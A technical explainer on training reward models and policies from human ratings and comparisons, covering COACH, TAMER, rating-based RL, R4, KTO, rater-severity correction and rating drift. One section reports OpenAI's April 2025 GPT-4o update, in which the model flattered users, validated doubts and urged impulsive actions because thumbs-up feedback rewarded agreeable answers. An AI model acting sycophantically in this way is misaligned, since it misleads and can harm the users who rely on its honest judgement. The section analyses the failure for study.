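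- **COACH** has a policy that stays with probability 0.80. The signal is positive, so staying becomes more likely. With a step size of 0.5, the probability rises to 0.83.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the first outcome with their real robot. They taught it to stay by giving it many rapid rewards. Later, a single reward for staying made it drive forward.

TAMER is the better choice, however, when the trainer grades on a fixed scale. If the trainer gives 5 for staying and 4 for going, TAMER learns directly that staying is better. COACH makes going more likely each time the robot tries it, because 4 is positive. On average, staying gains more, but the updates are noisy, as in a policy gradient without a baseline.

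*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses three things a trainer's signal might mean: the immediate reward for an action, whether the action was the one the trainer wanted, or the action's advantage. TAMER does badly when the signal is the immediate reward, because it ignores later rewards. The original COACH can also settle on a poor policy, because it ignores the discount factor, γ. If one path gives a reward of 4 now and 10 a step later, while another gives 10 now and nothing later, the second is better whenever γ is below 0.6, but COACH will favour the first. Shah and colleagues added the discount factor and proved that their version converges under all three meanings, assuming the trainer keeps to one of them throughout.

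Real trainers may not all give feedback in the same way. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions, some mostly punished mistakes, and some hardly responded. In one study, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them that the learner would take it as approval or as disapproval. A developer can therefore remove some of the ambiguity by explaining to trainers how the learner will use their signals.

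### Sorting attempts into classes

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not assume equal steps between ratings. A person watches a short clip and puts it in a class such as bad, neutral or good. The reward model predicts the return of each clip, and the method rescales these returns so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1.

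Boundaries B divide this range into classes, and the probability that a person puts a clip with return R in class i is

P(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (the sum of the same expression over all classes)

If R lies between the two boundaries of a class, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. For every other class, the exponent is negative or zero. A larger k means the person grades more consistently.

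The boundaries are set by the proportion of clips given each rating. Suppose someone rates ten clips, five as bad, three as neutral and two as good. The method sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted return and puts one boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth returns and the other halfway between the eighth and ninth. If the fifth and sixth returns are 0.3 and 0.5, and the eighth and ninth are 0.6 and 0.8, the boundaries are 0.4 and 0.7. With k = 30, a clip with a predicted return of 0.55 then has a 4% chance of being rated bad, 90% neutral and 6% good. If the person rated it neutral, the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.10. If the person rated it bad, the loss is 3.25, and training lowers the clip's predicted return.

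The method sets different boundaries for a strict grader who calls eight clips bad than for a generous one, so it adapts to how each person uses the scale. The boundaries only make the proportion of clips in each class match the person's ratings, and minimizing the loss moves the right clips into each class.

The probability of a middle class is highest when the return is roughly halfway between its boundaries. White and colleagues write that this holds for any class, at the exact midpoint, but multiplying out the formula shows that every exponent contains the same term, −kR², which cancels. The probability of "good" therefore keeps rising until R reaches 1, and that of "bad" keeps rising as R falls to 0. Training pulls the clips in each class towards a single value, even though a person may use "good" for both a decent jump and a superb one.

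### How many classes to use

A rating with more classes can carry more information. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, while a choice among five classes can carry up to 2.3 bits, a maximum reached only when people use all the classes equally often. If 90% of clips are bad, a rating of "bad" or "good" carries only 0.47 bits on average. White and colleagues acknowledge that such imbalance can hurt their method, particularly late in training.

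White and colleagues compared preference learning with ratings that used different numbers of classes. They tested both on two simulated robots, using a program that graded clips according to their true reward. For the robot called Walker, more classes worked better, and ratings with five or six classes beat preferences. For Quadruped, ratings with two or three classes beat preferences, but performance fell as the number of classes grew. They suggest that the program's evenly spaced class boundaries may have caused the decline.

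One of the researchers then rated clips of a running robot, Cheetah, using between two and eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. Each result is an average of only three runs, but the pattern makes sense because people can easily give each of four classes a meaning but find this hard with eight.

### Ratings and comparisons from 20 people

White and colleagues also recruited 20 people with no experience of these robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs, in random order. Both kinds of feedback trained a policy for the same robot.

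On average, people gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences. For Cheetah, where the two clips often looked very similar, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating. But each preference covers two clips, so people judged more clips per minute when comparing, about 17 against 14.

When people spent equal time on each method, policies trained on ratings did as well as or better than those trained on preferences for Cheetah and for Swimmer, a snake-like robot. Seven people worked on each robot, and their results varied a lot. One person's Cheetah ratings produced a final score below −10, while most of the other runs ended above 20. Ratings had a clearer advantage among the three best trainers on each robot, but this is weaker evidence because White and colleagues picked those trainers after seeing the results. The other six participants taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip.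 Both methods succeeded, and the researchers thought the best flip learned from ratings looked better.

In questionnaires, participants said comparisons were more demanding and discouraging than ratings, but they liked both equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. Everyone used only two rating classes, so the study doesn't show how well inexperienced people handle finer scales.

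### Learning from the order of the classes

R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, needs no boundaries. In each training step, it draws one attempt from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the grades.

Suppose it draws a bad, a neutral and a good clip, with grades 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model predicts returns of 4, 9 and 6. Counting from the lowest return, their ranks are 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and grade:

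((0 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)²) / 3 = 0.67

If training lowers the neutral clip's return and raises the good clip's until they swap places, the loss falls to zero.

Ordinary ranks don't work with gradient-based training because they stay the same until two returns swap order, and then they jump. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which vary gradually as the returns change. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while one set of soft ranks is 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

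Two clips in the same class never appear in the same draw, so training doesn't push their returns closer together. The reward model can therefore learn that one good clip is better than another if their features suggest it.

The paper proves that the loss is zero exactly when every attempt has a higher predicted return than every attempt in a lower class. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The person has a fixed reward in mind and grades without error, so each class covers its own range of returns.
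- The reward model is flexible enough to represent the person's reward.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks. A second proof allows small errors, up to about 0.39 of a rank with five classes.

Under these assumptions, the solutions always include the person's own reward, which the method of White and colleagues does not guarantee. No other method could narrow the solutions further without more assumptions.

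The set of solutions is still very large. Returns of 4, 6 and 9 give a loss of zero, and so do 4, 6 and 900, although they would have very different effects in policy-gradient training. The gaps between returns in a Bradley–Terry model at least depend on how often people disagree, whereas R4's depend on the network's structure and the details of training.

R4 uses only the order of the grades when they contain no noise, but when people make mistakes, it fits the average grade, as regression does. The paper shows that it still finds the right order if truly better attempts get higher grades on average. The assumption of equal steps between grades matters again here, because it gives an attempt that people call bad half the time and good half the time the same average as one that everybody calls neutral.

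### Changing the classes during training

Early in training, nearly every attempt is poor, and a fixed scale would put them all in the bottom class. R4 lets the classes change. At first, several classes separate poor attempts from terrible ones. As the learner improves, R4 merges these into a single low class and adds new ones at the top. This is simple because the loss depends only on the current order of the classes.

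In tests with simulated ratings, the researchers first compared R4 with the method of White and colleagues by training both on the same data from three robot tasks. R4 learned faster or achieved better final results on all three. The researchers then collected ratings during training on six other tasks and added three preference-learning methods to the comparison. R4 learned faster than all the other methods on three of these tasks and reached higher final returns on four. Every method had the same number of queries, so the preference methods required judgments of twice as many clips. The simulated ratings were also based on the true reward, which fits the guarantee's assumption that ratings are correct.

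Then, in a study on two of the robots, eight people each rated over 100 clips per robot, of which the researchers used 100. People could choose how many classes to use, add a class below their lowest if they saw something worse, and skip clips they were unsure about. They used 4 to 12 classes and often put clips with similar true rewards in different classes.

R4 also did better than the older rating method with these human ratings. Its average return was 1,410 against 724 on Hopper, a hopping robot, and −28 against −45 on Reacher, a robot arm. R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

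Some people put only one clip in a class. R4 has to include that clip in every draw, so one careless rating could have a large influence, though the results suggest this did little harm. Participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they never compared pairs. The study shows that R4 makes better use of ratings than its predecessor, but it doesn't show whether people should rate or compare.

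### When both attempts are bad

Ratings let a person say that two clips are both bad. A comparison only records which clip is better or that they are equal, so two bad clips can get the same answer as two excellent ones. White and colleagues add that a learner trained on comparisons can't tell how close it is to what the user wants.

Whether this extra information helps depends on the training method. If a later clip is rated "good", a rating method can place it above both bad ones without anyone comparing them. Methods that subtract each prompt's average score, such as GRPO, discard this information.

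### Yes-or-no ratings for language models

Language models can also learn from single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists behind prospect theory. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. With the typical values that Kahneman and Tversky measured, losing $100 feels about as bad as winning $250 feels good.

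Like DPO, KTO trains the policy directly. It starts from how much the policy has changed an answer's probability:

r = log(π / π_ref)

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of r over the policy's own answers. The value of an answer is then

- λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

and the loss is λ_D or λ_U minus this value. The constant β controls how quickly the value levels off. Take β and both weights as 1 and z₀ as 0.2. If the policy has doubled an answer's probability, r is 0.69 and σ(0.49) is 0.62. The loss is 0.38 if people liked the answer and 0.62 if they didn't. Training raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones.

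When both answers to a prompt are bad, KTO can make both less likely. DPO has to treat one as better or the two as tied, and its loss depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards.

KTO also differs from DPO when a label contradicts the policy. The DPO loss has its largest gradient when the policy strongly favours the answer that lost. KTO's gradient is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.018 when β(r − z₀) is 4 or −4, so KTO hardly changes a policy that strongly favours an answer marked as undesirable. This protects the policy from accidental clicks, but it also makes confident mistakes harder to correct.

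Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable answer for KTO, which matched or beat DPO. KTO still matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the desirable answers. This is useful because users rarely give equal numbers of positive and negative ratings, and a developer can adjust λ_D and λ_U to compensate for the imbalance.

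The researchers also tried a cruder method, giving every winning answer a reward of +1 and every losing answer −1, and training on these fixed answers with a variant of PPO. Surprisingly, this performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, though it was sensitive to its settings.

In the main comparison, an "undesirable" answer was one that had lost to another. It might still have been quite good, so these results are weak evidence about the value of real absolute judgements. The researchers report that KTO can succeed without labels taken from preference pairs, and they conclude that no single loss is best in every setting. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token.

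### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Chatbots collect yes-or-no ratings on a large scale through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

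The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.3. If the thumbs signal counts double, the flattering answer has the higher total, 2.1 to 2.0, and the policy learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

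Besides the thumbs ratings, OpenAI named changes to how the model used memory and fresher data as possible causes. It said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have contributed to the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these possible causes, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI account, emphasized feedback, saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

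OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem, as none of them tested specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

Asking users for comparisons instead of ratings would not necessarily have helped, because a user who enjoys flattery can prefer it to an honest answer as easily as give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI's trials with small groups of users already include side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

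## Making ratings comparable across people and over time

A reward model trained on pooled ratings treats every rating of 6 the same, no matter who gave it or when. Calibration means making a grade stand for the same quality across people, tasks and time. Without it, the reward model partly learns who did the grading. If a generous rater grades most of the long answers, the reward model tends to overrate length. Assigning answers to raters at random prevents such correlations, but differences between raters still add noise.

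### How raters differ

Some people grade the same work lower than others do, which researchers call severity. People also differ in how much of the scale they use. A cautious rater who uses only 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale makes excellent and mediocre answers look much alike. Others spread their grades over the whole scale even when quality hardly varies. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) studied this habit in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, using a series of listening tests that narrowed to fewer and better systems. In such a test, a good system can get a low grade because the others are better.

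Grades can also cluster at the top of the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analysed ratings from an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters graded summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Most of them rarely used the low grades, and 7 was especially common for accuracy and coherence. Two summaries that both get a 7 may differ in quality, but the grades don't record the difference. Three raters were consistently more lenient than the rest, and three were mostly harsher. One of the harsh raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

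A halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression influences grades that should be separate, such as when a summary gets a higher mark for accuracy because it is fluent. The effect is hard to measure because good summaries are often both fluent and accurate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for correlations between sub-scores that remained after accounting for each essay's quality and each grader's severity. The graders were language models, and asking for each sub-score in a separate request halved the effect. People could also grade one quality at a time, though it would take longer.

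Correlations don't show how severely someone grades, because adding 2 to all of a person's grades leaves their correlation with anyone else's unchanged. Sunkavalli had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest model's average grade was 219 points below the most lenient model's. On a set of English essays, the models' averages differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Large differences in severity are therefore avoidable, at least for professionals with a shared marking scheme.

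### Two raters and four essays

Suppose a lenient rater adds 2 to the true quality of every essay, and a harsh one subtracts 1. The lenient rater grades essays A and B, and the harsh one grades C and D. The last two columns show the grades after two common corrections. The first subtracts each rater's mean grade, and the second also divides the result by the standard deviation of that rater's grades.

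| Essay | True quality | Rater | Grade | Minus rater's mean | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Lenient | 7 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 4 | Lenient | 6 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | 6 | Harsh | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| D | 4 | Harsh | 3 | −1 | −1 |

The raw grades rank A first and B above C, although C is the best of the four essays. Subtracting each rater's mean puts C first, but it gives B and D different scores although they are equally good. The harsh rater's essays were better on average, 5 against 4.5, and the correction removed this difference in quality along with the difference in severity. The correction is only right if both raters saw equally good batches.

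Dividing by the standard deviation adds the assumption that quality varies equally within each batch. Here it happens to make B and D equal again, but it also ties A with C. When a rater gives only two grades and they differ, they always become +1 and −1, as in a GRPO group of two.

These assumptions are safer for large batches assigned at random. If the true quality of essays has a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two random batches of two essays typically differ by about 1. For batches of 100, they differ by about 0.14. Conference reviewers read only a few papers each. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) reports that John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

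### Overlapping assignments and anchors

A better correction needs at least one essay that both raters have graded. Suppose the harsh rater also grades B and gives it a 3, while the lenient rater gave it a 6. The difference of 3 must come from the raters, since the essay is the same. Subtracting 3 from the lenient rater's grades gives A 4, B 3, C 5 and D 3, which is the correct order, including the tie between B and D.

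All four grades are still 1 too low, because an overlap shows how two raters differ but not which of them is right. To correct the grades, the developer needs an anchor, which is an example with an agreed grade. If experts have agreed that B deserves a 4, the developer can subtract 2 from the lenient rater's grades and add 1 to the harsh one's, which recovers the true quality of every essay. One anchor is enough here because each rater's grades are all off by the same amount. If a rater also spreads grades out or bunches them together, the developer needs at least two anchors of different quality.

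With many raters, a developer can compare each person's grades with the average that other people gave the same items, then subtract the mean difference from that person's grades. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) does this for recordings of speech. The method assumes that the other raters are right on average. With only two raters, it overcorrects. The lenient rater appears to grade 3 points too high and the harsh one 3 points too low, so correcting both would change B's grades from 6 and 3 to 3 and 6.

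Real grades also contain random error, so a single shared example gives a poor estimate of severity. Sunkavalli found that recalibrating on 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that recalibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a model wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%. The models still disagreed about individual essays, which shifting the whole scale cannot fix.

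Shared examples can make ratings comparable across a very large group of people. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness. Its scale is based on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 ratings.

### Describing what each grade means

Developers can also try to prevent differences by describing the grades. In OpenAI's instructions for coherence, a 1 meant the summary was impossible to understand, a 4 meant it had mistakes or confusing phrasing that made it a bit hard to understand, and a 7 meant it was perfectly clear. The instructions didn't describe the other four grades. For accuracy, the instructions also described a 5, which meant the summary contained an unsupported statement, however small.

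This works only if raters interpret the descriptions the same way, which is easier for "any unsupported statement" than for "a bit hard to understand". Whitfill and Slocum used money as their unit, which is another attempt at a scale that means the same to everybody.

Describing what each grade means doesn't prevent ratings from crowding at the top of the scale. If 7 means "perfectly clear" and most summaries fit that description, 7 is the correct grade for all of them, and raters can't mark one as clearer than another. The scale then needs stricter criteria for its highest grades.

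### A severity and thresholds for each rater

Statistical models can estimate the quality of the work and the habits of the raters together. The many-facet Rasch model, which educational researchers have used since the late 1980s, compares the probability of each grade k with that of the grade just below it. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use,

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

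- θ is the quality of the answer.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since high marks may be harder to get for accuracy than for coherence.
- ρ is the rater's severity.
- τₖ is the rater's threshold for moving from grade k − 1 to grade k.

For two neighbouring grades, this is the logistic formula from the Bradley–Terry model, with δ + ρ + τₖ in place of the second answer's score. The table shows three raters grading the same answer as bad, okay or good, with θ = 1 and δ = 0.

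| Severity | Thresholds | Bad | Okay | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 1 | −1 and 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 0 | −3 and 3 | 2% | 87% | 12% |

The second rater is harsher than the first. The third is no harsher but has widely spaced thresholds, so calls nearly everything okay. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the actual grades most probable. Rating-based reinforcement learning also adapts its class boundaries to a person's habits, but it does so by matching the proportion of clips in each class, so it cannot tell a harsh rater from a poor batch of clips.

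The Rasch model needs overlapping assignments to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the essays. If the lenient rater's essays have no link to anyone else's, adding 1 to the quality of each essay and 1 to that rater's severity leaves every probability unchanged. Both versions then fit the grades equally well, and the model does no better than subtracting each rater's mean. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with enough overlap to connect all the raters.

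The standard model also assumes that raters are equally severe towards everything they grade. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual models for holding a rater's severity constant across the people being graded and ignoring the order in which the rater grades them. In the OpenAI data, a single rater's estimated severity varied with the model that wrote the summary, though some of these estimates came from few ratings.

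Correcting for the raters changed the ranking of the summarisers. By average grade, the top model was one that had learned from examples. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback overtook both it and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence that the corrected order is right. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each summariser, and each fit has its own arbitrary zero point, so comparisons between summarisers depend on how those zero points are aligned.

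Rasch models can also be used to check the scale itself. If the threshold for "good" is lower than the one for "okay", then "okay" is not the most likely grade at any level of quality, and merging it with a neighbour loses little. In the hate speech collection, five answers about calls for genocide were reduced to two because people didn't use the five in a consistent order. Sachdeva and Boudol found similar disorder when nine language models rated comments for violence, even though the models agreed well (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Good agreement therefore doesn't prove that every grade has a distinct meaning.

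*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) used a model of this family to combine veterinary experts' ratings of how much harm a false claim could do, with three ratings per claim. In this model, an expert's severity is how readily they see danger.

### Correcting ratings for a reward model

On a scale from 0 to 100, a separate threshold for every grade would be impractical. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives each rater a straight line instead:

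grade = slope × predicted reward + offset

The same reward model predicts the reward for every rater, so raters can be compared through its predictions even if they graded different answers. Any errors in those predictions carry over into the correction.

Many raters provide only a few grades, so their own lines are unreliable. Raj therefore moves each estimate towards the average rater's. The weight on a person's own estimate is

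τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² here is the variance of the true values between raters and V is the uncertainty of this person's estimate. If somebody's offset appears to be 20 points above average and V equals τ², the weight is one half and the method uses 10.

Raj tested this on ratings of chatbot answers by 1,394 people. With one line for everybody, predictions of a person's grades had a root mean squared error of 25.5 points. A separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and moving those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, a total reduction of 8.6%. Most of the gain came from the offsets. The remaining error is still nearly a quarter of the scale, so differences in severity and range explain only a small part of what made these grades hard to predict.

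A linear correction with a positive slope never changes the order of one person's grades, so accuracy in predicting which of two answers a person preferred stayed at 68.3%. The correction can still matter for training methods that use the size of the reward, not only the ranking. Raj reports that in a test with PPO, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence reached 1, while training on the corrected reward did not.

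### Standards that rise over time

Raters' severity can also change as they see better work, as the virtual dog experiment suggested. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a gradual shift of this kind on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website see answers from two unnamed language models and choose the better one, a tie or "both are bad".

One analysis covered 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. People became harder to satisfy, but they did not change their minds about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner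 showed no trend during 2024.

The rise was just as large among returning visitors, at 1.9 points a month, which suggests that it did not simply come from new visitors with higher standards. However, Chen and colleagues identified visitors by network address, which can cover several people. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023. Harder questions are another possible cause. The rise persisted on easy English prompts and in the seven most common languages, but the data did not include the text of the prompts, so some change in difficulty may have gone unnoticed.

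Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved enough that an average one from the end would have beaten an average one from the start about 78% of the time. A developer who looked only at the absolute verdicts would have seen no progress. A reward model trained on verdicts pooled across this period would likewise give newer answers too little credit. The method in R4 can account for the class changes because they are deliberate, but an ordinary set of ratings contains no record of changes in the raters' standards.

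Unchanged anchors can reveal the drift. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction works even if harder questions caused part of the rise, provided they affected all the models about equally.

Anchors are less informative in small studies. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea as an anchor. Its average grade rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Between the rounds, the team had adjusted its AI system to the first set of ratings, and the new ideas seemed better until the analysis allowed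 for the change in the anchor's grade. Because that change was itself uncertain, the study doesn't settle whether the ideas improved. A single researcher's grade for the anchor would have had to change by more than 4.4 points to be clear evidence that their standard had changed.

### What grades are worth when nothing is known about the raters

All these corrections assume that people distort quality in a particular way, often by shifting or stretching it evenly. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, give an example of a distortion that no linear correction can undo. A rater with strong opinions reports the square of the true value on average, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.9 becomes 0.81. A common response to such distortions is to keep only each rater's ranking, but Wang and Shah prove that this discards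 useful information.

In the simplest setting, there are two papers and two reviewers, and a coin toss decides who grades which paper. Each reviewer turns true quality into a grade by an unknown rule. Even an adversary may choose the rule, as long as the reviewer would always give a better paper a higher grade. Since each reviewer sees only one paper, there are no rankings, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and finds the better paper half the time.

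Always choosing the paper with the higher grade may be no better than guessing. If one reviewer's lowest grade is above the other's highest, this method always picks the lenient reviewer's paper, which is the better one half the time. Any other fixed method must choose the paper with the lower grade for some pair of grades. If both reviewers grade accurately and the papers get that pair of grades, the method will be wrong at least half the time.

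Wang and Shah's solution is to choose at random, but with odds that depend on the gap between the grades. If the grades are y₁ and y₂, their method picks the paper with the higher grade with probability

(1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|)) / 2

where w is a function that rises with the gap but stays below 1, such as w(x) = x/(1 + x). A gap of 1 gives a probability of 75%, and a gap of 4 gives 90%.

The lenient and harsh raters from the earlier example show why this works. Suppose they grade A and C, whose true qualities are 5 and 6, on a scale from 1 to 10.

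- If the lenient rater gets C, the grades are 8 for C and 4 for A. C leads by 4, and the method picks it with probability 0.90.
- If the lenient rater gets A, the grades are 7 for A and 5 for C. C trails by 2, and the method picks it with probability 0.17.

The average is 53%, which is better than guessing. Both reviewers would grade C higher than A, so the two grades C could get add up to more than the two A could get. So if C trails under one assignment, it leads by more under the other. Larger gaps get more weight, so the gain from the favourable assignment always exceeds the loss from the unfavourable one.

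The random method also works when many people each grade one of two items. Applying it to pairs of raters and taking a majority vote always beats guessing, while comparing the mean or median grades can be no better than guessing, however many people take part. For longer lists in which each reviewer grades two items, Wang and Shah start with a ranking that agrees with every reviewer's order, then use the grades to decide the order of some neighbouring items that the reviewers' orders leave open. If all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, this recovers the complete ranking more often than any method that uses order alone.

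The guaranteed improvement can be arbitrarily small. If the two raters differed by 30 points instead of 3, on a suitably longer scale, the method would choose C only 50.05% of the time. The method also loses accuracy when the raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with accurate reviewers, it made roughly a quarter fewer errors than guessing, while choosing the higher grade would have made none. With one biased reviewer, it made 9% fewer errors than guessing.

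The proof also requires papers to be assigned to reviewers at random, which isn't the case if reviewers choose their own. Random errors in the grades don't necessarily invalidate the proof, but Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's grades may not match their own rankings. Much of the human feedback for AI models comes from such tasks.

The result compares two ways of using grades that already exist, so it does not show that developers should collect ratings instead of comparisons. If one of these reviewers could read both papers, that reviewer's comparison would be right every time in the version without random errors, compared with 53%. The method also produces only an order, so it does not supply the calibrated amounts that policy-gradient training would need.

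## How consistently people compare and rate

Developers often justify collecting comparisons by saying that people compare more reliably than they rate. Most experiments support this for single judgements, but the size of the advantage varies a lot, and some widely quoted figures overstate it.

### Comparison as noisy subtraction

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a mathematical account of comparison called the law of comparative judgement. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, use its simplest version. Every item has a true quality q, and a person who compares A with B perceives the difference plus a random error:

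A wins if q_A − q_B + error > 0

The error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A person picks the better item 84% of the time if the gap equals σ and 98% of the time if it equals 2σ. The Bradley–Terry model works the same way with a slightly different curve.

In the matching model, a rating is the item's quality plus an error with standard deviation σ_c. If people compared two items by grading each in their heads and subtracting, the two errors would combine and σ would equal √2 × σ_c. There would then be no reason to ask for comparisons if grades took the same effort to collect, because anyone could subtract the grades afterwards. Comparisons can be the better source only if people judge them more accurately than they would by grading both items and subtracting.

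They have to be noticeably more accurate, because a comparison records only which item won. For two items of nearly equal quality, the winner alone provides 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the noisy difference itself. One comparison therefore reveals as much about the gap as two grades if its error is about 80% of the silent-grading error. If the gap is 2σ, the winner is almost certain beforehand and provides only 13% of the information, so the error would have to be about 36% as large. (This assumes that raters don't round their grades and all use the scale in the same way, which favours ratings.)

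### Identifying one item at a time

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can easily tell two neighbouring tones apart but do badly when they hear one tone on its own and have to name its position in a larger set. Psychologists measure performance on this naming task in bits, with three bits for perfectly identifying eight equally likely tones.

*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists limits found in experiments, including 1.7 bits for the saltiness of a solution, 2.3 bits for pitch in two of three studies, and 3.1 to 3.5 bits for hue. A limit of 2.3 bits corresponds to identifying about five pitches without mistakes. Adding more tones doesn't raise the limit, and spacing them further apart hardly helps. In one experiment, widening the range from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz had almost no effect.

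Essays differ in many ways at once, while these tones differed only in pitch, so five is not a fixed limit for grades. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a scale from 0 to 100 collects much more information than a short one.

Stewart and colleagues argue that people do so badly because they judge each item against the previous one rather than in isolation. In their model, a person estimates the difference between the two items and adds it to the previous item's correct label. Someone who has just learned that the last tone was number 4, and hears the next as two steps higher, answers 6.

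People's answers were already well known to shift towards the previous item. An earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater suggests that this shift is more than a bias in an absolute judgement. People identified eight levels of loudness, and each sound was randomly either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, but accuracy fell. If the shift were only a bias, reducing it should have raised accuracy.

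The theory remains disputed. In some experiments people's answers also shifted towards the scale they had used the day before, so they must remember something about absolute levels. Critics objected in 2007 that the model could explain why accuracy increases after a large jump between items only by fitting other results worse. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the increase when fitted to individual answers, though it underestimates how large the increase is. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments as evidence against the theory.

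Whichever side is right, a grade can depend on what the rater saw just before. The model doesn't apply directly to grading essays, because it relies on people learning the correct answer each time.

### Seven tasks with crowd workers

Shah and colleagues tested whether people compare two items by first rating each one in their heads. They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and recruited 100 workers for each task. They randomly assigned each worker to either compare pairs of items or give each item a number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, counting a tie as half an error.

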